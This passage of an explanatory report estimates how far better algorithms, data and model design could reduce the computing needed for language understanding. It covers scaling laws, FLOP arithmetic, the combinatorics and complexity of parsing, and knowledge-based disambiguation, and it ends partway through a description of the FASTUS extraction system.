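# How far better software can cut the computing needed to understand natural language

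## What counts as language understanding, compute and a software gain

Natural language understanding is the field of computer science that aims to get machines to work out what ordinary speech and writing mean. The words of an ordinary sentence rarely determine its meaning on their own. In "I saw her duck", the last word may refer to a bird or a quick movement of the head, and a listener decides between them from the rest of the conversation and general knowledge of the world. The programs that do this best at present are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next and need a great deal of computing both to build and to run.

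Better chips can make that computing cheaper, and better software (algorithms, training text and model design) can reduce how much of it is needed. It is an open question whether software alone could cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude (three or more factors of ten, or at least a thousandfold). Published estimates of the yearly gain from software range from about 1.6 times to over 10 times, partly because people measure different things under the same name.

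### Scores and losses in place of understanding

Nobody can measure understanding directly, so researchers set a measurable target, often a test score, and ask how little computing is needed to reach it. One common test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family of language models, reports MMLU scores of 69.4% for the smallest model and 87.3% for the largest.

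The alternative is a quantity called loss. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words; an English token in Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and researchers average it over a large body of text. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one quarter, and zero if it was one. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero on real text, because writers are not wholly predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls this floor the irreducible loss, the entropy of natural text.

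Each substitute is an incomplete measure of understanding. Loss is an average, and the hard parts of understanding can be rare. Suppose the meaning of a 1,000-token page depends on one pronoun, and a model that misreads it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1, where a better model gives 0.9. The misreading raises the loss on that token by 2.2 but the average over the page by only 0.0022, about a tenth of one percent of a typical loss of 2. Loss per token also depends on how text is split into tokens, so figures from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

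Test scores have the opposite problem. They measure particular abilities, and they depend on how the test is given. The small Llama 3 model scored 69.4% on MMLU when given five sample questions, and 73.0% when given none but told to reason step by step, with no change to its training. MMLU also tests knowledge of chemistry and law at least as much as it tests reading English. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. The compute needed for a given score may therefore fall more than the compute needed for the understanding that the score is meant to represent.

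### Parameters, architectures and scaling laws

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns. Training means repeatedly running text through the model, comparing its predictions with what came next, and slightly adjusting every parameter in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

A model's architecture is the way its parameters fit together, and two architectures matter for most of the evidence. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard choice for language until about 2017, processes tokens one at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, overwriting part of it at each step. If a pronoun refers to a name forty words back, some trace of the name must survive forty rounds of overwriting. The transformer, which has since replaced the LSTM, keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much weight each new token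 should give to each earlier one. It can also process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives the switch from LSTMs to transformers as its first example of software progress.

Loss falls with size in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in compute, provided that they divided the compute well between model size and data:

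L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Such a formula is called a scaling law. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. Conversely, a new method that lowers loss by 5% at the same compute is equivalent to using about 2.8 times the compute. Modest improvements in prediction therefore become large factors when expressed as compute, and so do modest errors in measuring loss.

Two years later *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised the recipe. Its formula has the form

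L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants fitted to some 400 training runs. The best use of a fixed budget turned out to be roughly 20 tokens per parameter, far more text than most large models had received. For the budget that had trained a model called Gopher, the formula recommended a model a quarter of the size with four times the text. The researchers built one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. That was a software gain without any new machinery in it.

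### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products, so each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. During training there is also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass: it needs derivatives for the parameters and again for the inputs. Two operations forward and four backward give the rules of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues set out:

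- training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP;
- reading one token with the finished model takes about 2 × parameters FLOP.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, close to the scale of the smallest Llama 3, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Reading a page of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000, or 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. The model would have to read about 45 billion pages to use as much compute as its training did. A thousandfold cut would reduce the compute for reading a page to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which by the same rule is what a model with 8 million parameters would use.

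For the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the training rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same figure, but may well have used the same rule to get it. For designs that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the rules should count only the active ones. The rules also leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, says these are usually under 10% of the total. With the dimensions of the small Llama 3, they are under 2% for a 1,000-token page, but their share grows with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens they would take about twice as much computing as everything else.

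Training compute is used once, while inference compute, the work of reading and writing with the finished model, is used every time the model runs. Using more compute in training can reduce the amount needed for inference. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule above, nearly the same as the 8-billion-parameter example, yet Chinchilla needs almost nine times the compute to read a page. Meta trained that smaller model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that minimise loss for a given amount of training compute, because a small model takes less compute to run. This counts as waste if we measure only training compute, but as a saving if we measure inference compute. Inference compute also depends on how many tokens the model handles. A system that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning about our page uses ten times as much compute on the reasoning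 as on reading the page.

### Software, chips and prices

In this report, software progress means any reduction in compute that algorithms, data or training methods make possible at a fixed level of performance. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI prefers the broader term because much of the gain may come from better data.

Faster chips do not count as a software gain, because they perform the same 1.6 × 10¹³ operations in less time or for less money. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016.

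The price a user pays to have a page read reflects all of these factors. If software cut the operations threefold in a year and chips delivered 49% more computing per dollar, the cost would fall about 4.5 times, and someone who saw only the price might credit software with the whole drop. The price also changes with profit margins, on both the chips and the service, and with the share of a chip's rated speed that a program uses, which was about 40% when Meta trained its largest Llama 3. A FLOP count is also an imperfect measure, because it counts a multiplication of two 4-bit numbers the same as one of two 16-bit numbers, though the first needs much less circuitry and energy.

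### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure. Suppose the old method scores 60% on a test with 10²¹ FLOP of training, and the new method scores 70% with the same amount. Researchers then estimate how much compute the old method would need to score 70%. If it would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

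Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start instead from the compute the old method uses, C. If the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C). Writing the gain as a function allows for scale-dependent gains, which change with the amount of compute. The two procedures agree when a gain is the same at every scale. If the gain is scale-dependent, a claim that one method is "5 times more efficient" is incomplete unless it also gives the compute budget.

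The size of a software gain also depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to estimate how much OpenAI had gained by tuning a model on examples of people following instructions and then on human preferences. The gain was more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and more than 130-fold on some other language tests, but on many there was none. The gain on following instructions therefore does not amount to a thousandfold cut in the compute needed to understand language.

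In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual count includes only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI points out that leaving out the larger model's compute makes the gain look bigger. This omission matters little when estimating the compute needed to run the small model, but it can seriously distort estimates of the compute needed to produce the same ability from nothing.

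### From yearly rates to a thousandfold

If the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor g every year, a thousandfold cut takes 3 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly gain | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to halve the compute | Time to a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.20 | 18 months | about 15 years |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 8 months | about 6 years |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 4 months | 3 years |

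Estimates of the yearly rate differ so much that a thousandfold cut would take three years by one and fifteen by another. Both figures assume that the rate stays constant, and at 1.6 times a year it would have to do so for longer than the transformer has existed.

### A fixed ability and the best model of the day

Developers have mostly used the compute saved by better software to train more capable models, not to reduce their total use. The table, by contrast, concerns a fixed ability, such as scoring 70% on a given test. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 700 times as much as the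 8-billion-parameter example.

A better model does not always take more compute to train. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. But over several years, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen while the compute used to train the best models has risen, and both trends can continue. If software cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a thousandfold cut would take about six years. A model equal to today's best would then need a thousandth of the training compute, while the best model at that time would, on the present trend, use about 25,000 times as much as today's best.

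## Theory: how ambiguity multiplies the readings of a sentence

The ten-word sentence "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope" can be read in several ways. The speaker may have looked through the telescope, the man may have been carrying it, or it may stand on the hill. This ambiguity is structural because the words keep their meanings and only their grouping into phrases varies. The sentence also has a lexical ambiguity, since "saw" can be the past tense of "see" or the present tense of a verb for cutting wood. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, must handle both kinds. Each grammatical structure it can assign to a sentence is a parse, and the number of parses rises so steeply with sentence length that Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, described it as a major problem for the whole field.

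### Counting the parses

In the telescope sentence, "on the hill" can modify "saw" or "man", and "with the telescope" can modify "saw", "man" or "hill". That makes six combinations, but grammar excludes one of them. If "on the hill" goes with "saw", then "with the telescope" cannot reach back across it to "man". Five parses remain:

- the man is on the hill, and the telescope is on the hill too, as a feature of it;
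- the man is on the hill and has the telescope;
- the man is on the hill, and the speaker looks through the telescope;
- the seeing takes place on the hill, and the hill is the one with the telescope;
- the seeing takes place on the hill and through the telescope.

Church and Patil found the general rule by starting with nouns. They gave their parser, EQSP, sentences such as "It was the number of products of products of products", and it found 1, 2, 5 and 14 parses as the number of "of" phrases went from one to four. These are Catalan numbers, a series that counts the ways of bracketing a string of items into pairs:

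Cat(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

The predictions held for up to nine phrases, where there are 4,862 parses.

When a verb has an object, it is also uncertain where the object ends. Suppose n phrases follow the object and the first i of them belong to it. The object then has Cat(i) structures, and the other phrases can attach to the verb, or to nouns inside one another, in Cat(n − i) ways. Summing Cat(i) × Cat(n − i) for every i from 0 to n gives Cat(n + 1). For the telescope sentence the sum is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, as in the list. One phrase gives 2 parses, three give 14, four give 42 and ten give 58,786. In long sentences, each further phrase multiplies the total by nearly four.

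The exact count depends on the verb. "Put" needs a phrase that gives a location, so "Put the block in the box on the table" has only two parses, the next lower number in the series. In a footnote, Church and Patil also suggest treating "see" as two verbs with different requirements, which would change the counts but not their long-run rate of growth.

When a word is ambiguous, the parse counts for its different readings are added together. In one example, the word "total" gives five parses as a noun and two as a verb, or seven altogether. Both senses of "saw" fit the telescope sentence, so it really has ten parses. When parts of a sentence are independent, their parse counts are multiplied. "The man on the hill saw the boy with a telescope yesterday in the morning" has one structure for the subject, two for the verb and its object, and three for the expressions of time, which makes six parses.

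### One table for all the parses

A parser does not have to write out these structures one at a time, because they share most of their pieces. The standard way to exploit this is the CKY algorithm, which dates from the 1960s and takes its name from Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It works with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases that apply whatever the surrounding words are. Each rule must either label a single word or join exactly two parts. Apart from the labels for words, the telescope sentence needs six rules:

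- sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase
- verb phrase → verb + noun phrase
- verb phrase → verb phrase + prepositional phrase
- noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase
- noun phrase → article + noun
- prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase

The algorithm fills a table that has one cell for every stretch of consecutive words (55 cells here), working from the shortest stretches to the longest. It runs as follows when "saw" is the past tense of "see".

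1. It labels the single words: "saw" is a verb, "hill" a noun, and so on.
2. It tries each pair of neighbouring words and finds three noun phrases: "the man", "the hill" and "the telescope".
3. Among the stretches of three words it finds the prepositional phrases "on the hill" and "with the telescope" and the verb phrase "saw the man".
4. For every longer stretch it tries each point of division, looks up the two halves in the table and checks whether a rule joins them. "Saw the man on the hill" is a verb phrase in two ways, since the division can fall after "saw" or after "man". The algorithm enters "verb phrase" once and records both divisions.
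5. For the nine words from "saw" to "telescope", three divisions succeed. The one after "saw" leaves a noun phrase that already has two structures, the one after "man" gives one parse, and the one after "hill" uses the verb phrase with two structures. Three recorded divisions therefore stand for all five parses.

A sentence of n words has about n²/2 stretches of consecutive words, each of which can be split in two at up to n − 1 points. The parser has (n³ − n)/6 splits to try in total, and it may have to check every grammar rule at each one. The time therefore grows as gn³, where g is the size of the grammar. The next table compares this with the number of parses for "I saw the man" followed by three-word phrases.

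| Prepositional phrases | Words | Parses | Divisions to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 165 |
| 4 | 16 | 42 | 680 |
| 10 | 34 | 58,786 | 6,545 |
| 20 | 64 | about 24 billion | 43,680 |

For short sentences, the table takes more work than listing the parses individually. By ten phrases it clearly takes less, and by twenty it is the only practical way to represent all the parses.

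### Parsing by matrix multiplication

*General context-free recognition in less than cubic time* (Valiant, 1974) showed how to fill the table with fewer operations when the text is long enough. For the rule that joins a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, the parser can make a square grid of zeros and ones, with a one in row i and column k if the words from position i to position k form a verb phrase, and a second grid for prepositional phrases. To apply the rule everywhere at once, the parser needs every pair (i, j) for which, at some k, the first grid has a one at (i, k) and the second has a one at (k, j). This is Boolean matrix multiplication, which known methods can do in fewer than n³ steps.

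The parser must find short phrases before the longer ones that contain them, so it has to multiply matrices repeatedly. The usual shortcuts for repeated multiplication assume that (ab)c equals a(bc), which is false for grammar rules. Valiant solved this by splitting the table recursively into overlapping parts, which adds almost no computation. With Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two-by-two matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight, his parser takes time proportional to n^2.81.

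Any lower exponent for matrix multiplication also lowers the exponent for Valiant's parser. The best known exponent was about 2.373 when Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams reviewed the problem in *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* (2015). In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Two expositions, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026), have since given their own versions of the argument. OpenAI now also claims that no method can beat 9/4, but NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that this claim has yet to be independently verified.

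These exponents are of little use for parsing sentences. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's release, points out that the 9/4 proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so nobody can say how large a matrix must be before the method saves computation. Even Strassen's much simpler method saves computation only for matrices larger than about 100 by 100, as Lee (2002) reports in *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*, and few sentences have 100 words.

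Running time also depends on the size of the grammar, g. Abboud and colleagues give Valiant's running time as g²n^ω, where ω is the exponent, and CKY's as gn³. Lee mentions a grammar for part of English with 22,773 rules. If we take that number as g and ignore all other constants, Valiant's method with an exponent of 2.25 would be faster than CKY only for sentences of more than 600,000 words.

### Why a much faster general parser is unlikely

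A fast parser that avoided matrix multiplication would be a breakthrough in its own right, because Lee proved that any parser that runs in time gn^(3−ε), and keeps its results in a form that is quick to look up, can be converted into a method for multiplying m × m Boolean matrices in time m^(3−ε/3). The proof writes the two matrices into a grammar, with a rule for every entry that is 1. Further rules join a phrase from the first matrix to a phrase from the second only if their indices match, so the parser computes the product by working out which phrases fit where. A parser running in time gn^2.43 would give a multiplication method about as fast as Strassen's.

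Lee's construction needs a huge grammar and a short string. It uses more than 500,000 rules for a string of 33 words, over twenty times as many as the English grammar just mentioned. Abboud and colleagues make this their main objection, and note that the theorem does not rule out a parser whose time grows linearly with the length of the sentence but as the cube of the grammar's size.

Their own result closes that gap by using a single fixed grammar. It starts from the k-clique problem, which is to decide whether a network of n points contains k points that are all connected to one another. They encode the network as a string that fits the grammar only if such a group exists. If a parser takes time T(n) on a string of length n, the clique problem can be solved in time of order T(n^(k/3+1)). A parser running in time n² would find groups of 30 in time n^22, whereas the best known method, even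 with the new exponent of 2.25, needs n^22.5. Computer scientists have looked for better clique algorithms for decades without success, so a general parser that beats Valiant's exponent is unlikely. Recent progress on matrix multiplication does not weaken this argument, since it speeds up both the clique algorithms and Valiant's parser.

Both results are conditional and concern parsers that must handle every context-free grammar. Abboud and colleagues say that a faster parser could exist for languages with special properties, and English may well have some.

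### What richer grammars cost

Context-free rules cannot describe some constructions. In Swiss German, for example, a row of nouns can pair in order with a later row of verbs. Tree-adjoining grammar can describe such patterns because it lets one piece of structure wrap around another. The wrapping piece has a gap in the middle, so the parser must record four positions for it instead of two, and combining two pieces adds two more. The standard algorithms therefore take time proportional to n⁶. Lee cites a result by Giorgio Satta that any substantial improvement on gn⁶ would also give a faster way to multiply Boolean matrices.

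Other formalisms are harder to parse. In *Computational Complexity and Natural Language* (1987), Barton, Berwick and Ristad showed that agreement and lexical ambiguity together can make parsing NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They encoded logic puzzles as sentences in which each ambiguous word stands for a variable that may be true or false. Agreement rules force the word to take the same value wherever it appears, so a parser that finds a grammatical reading has solved the puzzle. However, these proofs treat the grammar as part of the input. For one fixed grammar with a limited set of features, a parser can expand the features into context-free rules and work in cubic time, though the expanded grammar may be enormous.

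### What the bounds mean for real sentences

All these bounds describe how the work grows as sentences become longer, but real sentences are short. With ten prepositional phrases, the telescope sentence has 34 words and 6,545 divisions to try. Trying all 22,773 rules at each division takes about 1.5 × 10⁸ checks. The 8-billion-parameter language model from the previous section would use about 5.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to read the same sentence, counting each word as one token. That is more than 3,000 times as many operations. The comparison is rough, because a rule check is not a FLOP and converting a grammar into two-part rules can enlarge it considerably. But the margin is wide and a sensible program would skip most of the checks, so representing every context-free parse of a sentence takes relatively little computing.

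That conclusion depends on the grammar. For tree-adjoining grammars, the bound includes the sixth power of 34, which is about 1.5 billion. Multiplying that by thousands of rules gives more operations than the language model uses. Tree-adjoining parsers may stay well below this bound on ordinary text, but the bound does not guarantee this.

People seem to understand sentences without searching exhaustively through the possible parses. Their reading time grows roughly in line with the number of words, and they seldom notice that a sentence has dozens of parses. They also make mistakes that CKY would not. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. A CKY parser keeps both analyses of "raced" in its table, whereas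 readers appear to favour one early and have to go back when it fails. This strategy saves work on most sentences but occasionally fails, and a program could use it too.

A parser can also save work by putting off the choice between groupings. Church and Patil noticed that long strings of prepositional phrases are hard for most parsing algorithms but apparently not for people. They proposed that a parser count the phrases, note that every grouping is possible, and wait for information that rules some of them out. For their sample grammar, this cut the time from cubic to almost linear. On our 34-word sentence, going from 6,545 steps to 34 is a reduction by a factor of about 190 from software alone, but in a part of the task that already took little computing.

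A program must still choose among the parses, a step Church and Patil leave to an "oracle" that supplies the answer. One way to build one is to estimate a probability for each grammar rule from text and have CKY keep the most probable parse of each stretch of words, which preserves the cubic running time. Rule probabilities alone are not enough, as two examples from Sarkar's lecture notes, *Statistical Learning of Natural Language*, show. In "I bought the shirt with pockets" the last phrase describes the shirt, and in "I washed the shirt with soap" it describes the washing. The two sentences have the same sequence of word categories, and the probabilities of the individual words are the same under either parse, so they cancel out when the parses are compared. The rule probabilities therefore favour the same structure for both sentences, and one of the two will be parsed wrongly.

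To get both right, the program has to consider the particular words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million pairs, and a trillion combinations of a verb, its object and the noun in the phrase that follows. None of the theorems above puts a lower limit on the compute needed to store or learn which of these combinations make sense.

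## Theory: idioms, context and knowledge of the world

A program can parse a sentence correctly without determining its meaning. A well-known example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, is "The box was in the pen." In his story, a small boy has been looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. The grammar is clear, but "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

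### What readers bring to the text

Readers choose between the two meanings of "pen" because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and neither the sentence nor an ordinary dictionary entry gives that fact.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the work on machine translation, argued that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who add their own knowledge to what is on the page, and that a machine would still fail even if its memory could hold a whole book. He also pointed out that a method based on neighbouring words can go wrong when the same words change places. It would correctly translate "pen" as the French "plume" in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand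 was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that people could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this absurd, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

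This argument is about what a program must know, and we can infer little from it about how many operations the program needs. Once the program has the relative sizes, choosing the playpen may take very little computing. Bar-Hillel also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His strongest claim turned out to be wrong, since large language models now routinely handle sentences of this kind. But they do so after training on far more text than any encyclopedia contains, so he was right that a program must get the knowledge from somewhere.

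Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In his example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. To tell who "they" are, the reader needs to know something about the motives of councils and protesters. Both versions of a schema have the same parse, so a rule such as "choose the subject" or "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong.

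### Idioms and other multiword expressions

Even a program that knows every word in a phrase may not be able to work out what the phrase means. Nothing in "kick", "the" and "bucket" leads to "die". Sag, Baldwin and colleagues (2002), in *Multiword Expressions*, treat idioms as part of a much larger class of word combinations with some property that general rules do not predict. They sort the class mainly by how much the form can vary:

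- Fixed expressions, such as "by and large", do not change at all.
- Semi-fixed expressions change a little. "Kick the bucket" can become "kicked the bucket", but "the bucket was kicked" describes only a real bucket. Compound nouns such as "car park" also belong here.
- Flexible expressions allow their parts to move or take modifiers. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to a secret, so "the beans were spilled" keeps the idiomatic meaning. This group also includes verbs with particles, such as "look up", and phrases such as "take a walk", in which the noun carries most of the meaning.
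- Institutionalised phrases, such as "traffic light", mean what their parts suggest, but convention has settled on these words and not on others that would serve equally well.

These expressions are common. Sag and colleagues note that 41% of the entries in one version of WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, contain more than one word.

The simplest treatment is to list every expression as if it were a single long word with spaces. This works for "by and large" but fails for most others. "Look up the tower" can mean to glance up at the tower or to consult a reference book about it, whereas "look the tower up" can only mean the second, and listing fixed strings does not capture how the two word orders are related. The list also grows quickly. "Take" has five forms. If "walk" can follow any of four words such as "a" and "another", with one of a hundred adjectives or none in between,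 "take a walk" alone needs 5 × 4 × 101, or 2,020, strings, and "take a hike" and "take a trip" would each need their own set.

A pattern with slots can replace all 2,020 strings, and a program can look up a pattern quickly even in a large dictionary. The program must then decide whether the writer means the idiom. "The farmer kicked the bucket" is literal if milk runs across the floor in the next sentence, but probably idiomatic if his son inherits the land. Deciding this takes the same sort of knowledge as choosing between two meanings of "pen". In terms of computing, an idiom is therefore mostly one more ambiguous item.

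### Interpretation as inference to the best explanation

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, gives a single account of all these choices. In *Interpretation As Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed for TACITUS, a text-understanding system at the research institute SRI International. They define the interpretation of a text as the minimal explanation of why the text would be true. The program translates the sentence into logic and tries to prove it from what the writer and reader both know. It may assume whatever the proof is missing, but each assumption adds a penalty, and the program looks for the proof with the lowest total.

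Applied to Bar-Hillel's sentence, with costs invented for illustration, the method works like this:

| What the program has to explain | Cost if "pen" is a playpen | Cost if "pen" is a writing pen |
|---|---|---|
| The box is the one John was looking for | 0 | 0 |
| There is such a pen in the house | 3 | 2 |
| The box fits inside it | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 3 | 22 |

Writing pens are slightly more common in houses than playpens, which alone would favour the wrong meaning. But to fit the box in a writing pen, the program would have to assume a miniature box or a gigantic pen, and either assumption carries a large penalty. The method also covers loose uses of words. An office cannot make a telephone call, so in "The Boston office called" the program assumes that somebody who works there did.

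### How the combinations grow

The choices made in interpreting a text depend on one another. In "The bat hit the pitcher, and it broke", the bat may be an animal or a wooden club, the pitcher may be a baseball player or a jug, and "it" may be the bat or the pitcher. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If only clubs and jugs break, four remain. In two, the club broke after hitting a player or a jug, and in the other two, the jug broke after being hit by an animal or a club. A program that settles "pitcher" first and "it" afterwards risks a contradiction.

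Twenty choices with two options each give about a million combinations. A 1,000-token page could easily contain 60 such choices, which give about 10¹⁸ combinations. Even at one operation each, trying them all would take about 70,000 times the 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP that a language model with 8 billion parameters uses to read the page.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, such as the senses of the words on a page, that shows which facts depend directly on which, together with the probabilities. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found a method for any of those problems that is fast on all inputs. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*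 explains that the running time is exponential in the size of the network in the worst case, but that some algorithms do better on certain classes of network.

Tom Bylander and colleagues proved in 1991 that abduction, as the task of finding the most plausible set of hypotheses that explains all the data, is NP-hard too. Part of the difficulty is choosing between hypotheses that exclude each other, such as the two meanings of "pen". Abduction can also be hard for reasons other than the number of explanations to list. *Abductive and Default Reasoning* reports that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly, but that it is NP-hard to decide whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis. Similarly, it may be easy to find one coherent reading of a page but hard to establish whether any coherent reading takes "pen" to mean a writing instrument.

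### From the worst case to ordinary text

Faster hardware would help little with the worst case in these proofs, so they don't show that understanding language needs powerful computers. If the work doubled with every further two-way choice, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time. People read a few words a second, which suggests that ordinary text mostly avoids the worst case, or that readers get the hard cases wrong without noticing.

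A program can avoid trying every combination if the dependencies between choices are local. Suppose each of the sixty choices on a page depends directly only on the five before it. The program can then work through the page in order, keeping the best score for each of the 32 possible settings of the latest five choices and trying two options for the next. That takes 64 steps per choice and 3,840 in all, instead of 10¹⁸. A parser saves work in the same way with its table of shared pieces. The method fails when a pronoun at the bottom of the page depends on a name at the top.

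A program can also avoid examining every combination of choices if one interpretation stands out. Suppose the correct interpretation of the page has a probability of 0.2, and a program makes its choices one at a time, dropping any partial interpretation whose probability falls below 0.2. The partial interpretations at any stage exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and at most five can survive. With two options for each of sixty choices, the program examines no more than 600 partial interpretations. Writers usually try to be understood, so one interpretation should often stand out, though less so in poetry or badly drafted contracts. The saving assumes that the program can estimate the probability of a partial interpretation with little computing, and accurate estimates require the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a machine could not have.

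A program can also approximate, using sampling or rules of thumb. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a short overview from the French national research centre CNRS, cites a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that approximate inference is also NP-hard, so no such method is guaranteed to give a good answer quickly on every input. This is a weak objection for ordinary reading, because human readers can't guarantee that either.

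Bar-Hillel made a sharper objection to counting combinations at all. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence, translated word by word, might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. But Bar-Hillel argued that the remaining ambiguities, which neighbouring words do not settle, take many times the effort of all the others, and that no effort would resolve the last few percent. Greatly reducing the number of combinations may therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

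### Stored patterns in place of search

SRI later replaced abduction with stored patterns for one practical task, reading news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filling in a database with the attackers, victims, weapons and places. The results show roughly what such a change can gain and lose. Researchers measured recall, the share of the possible answers that a system got right, and precision, the share of its own answers that were right. TACITUS, which tried to explain every sentence, reached 24% recall and 40% precision. Its replacement, FASTUS, reached 44% recall and 55% precision (Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues, 1993, *FASTUS*). The time to process 100 messages fell from 36 hours to 11 minutes (Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, 1992, *Description of the FASTUS System*), a factor of nearly 200, although a faster computer may account for some of it.

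FASTUS works in four steps:

1. It searches each sentence for 253 trigger words, such as "hostage", and skips most sentences that have none.
2. It groups the words into short phrases, such as "the newly elected president", using a table of 43,000 word forms that it prepares in advance. It does not try to decide where prepositional phrases attach, which Appelt and colleagues consider impossible to do reliably without much of people's knowledge of the world.
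3. It compares the phrases with 95 patterns. "Guerrillas attacked Merino's home" fits a pattern for an attacker, a victim and a building, and the program records an attack.
4. It merges records that seem to describe the same event.

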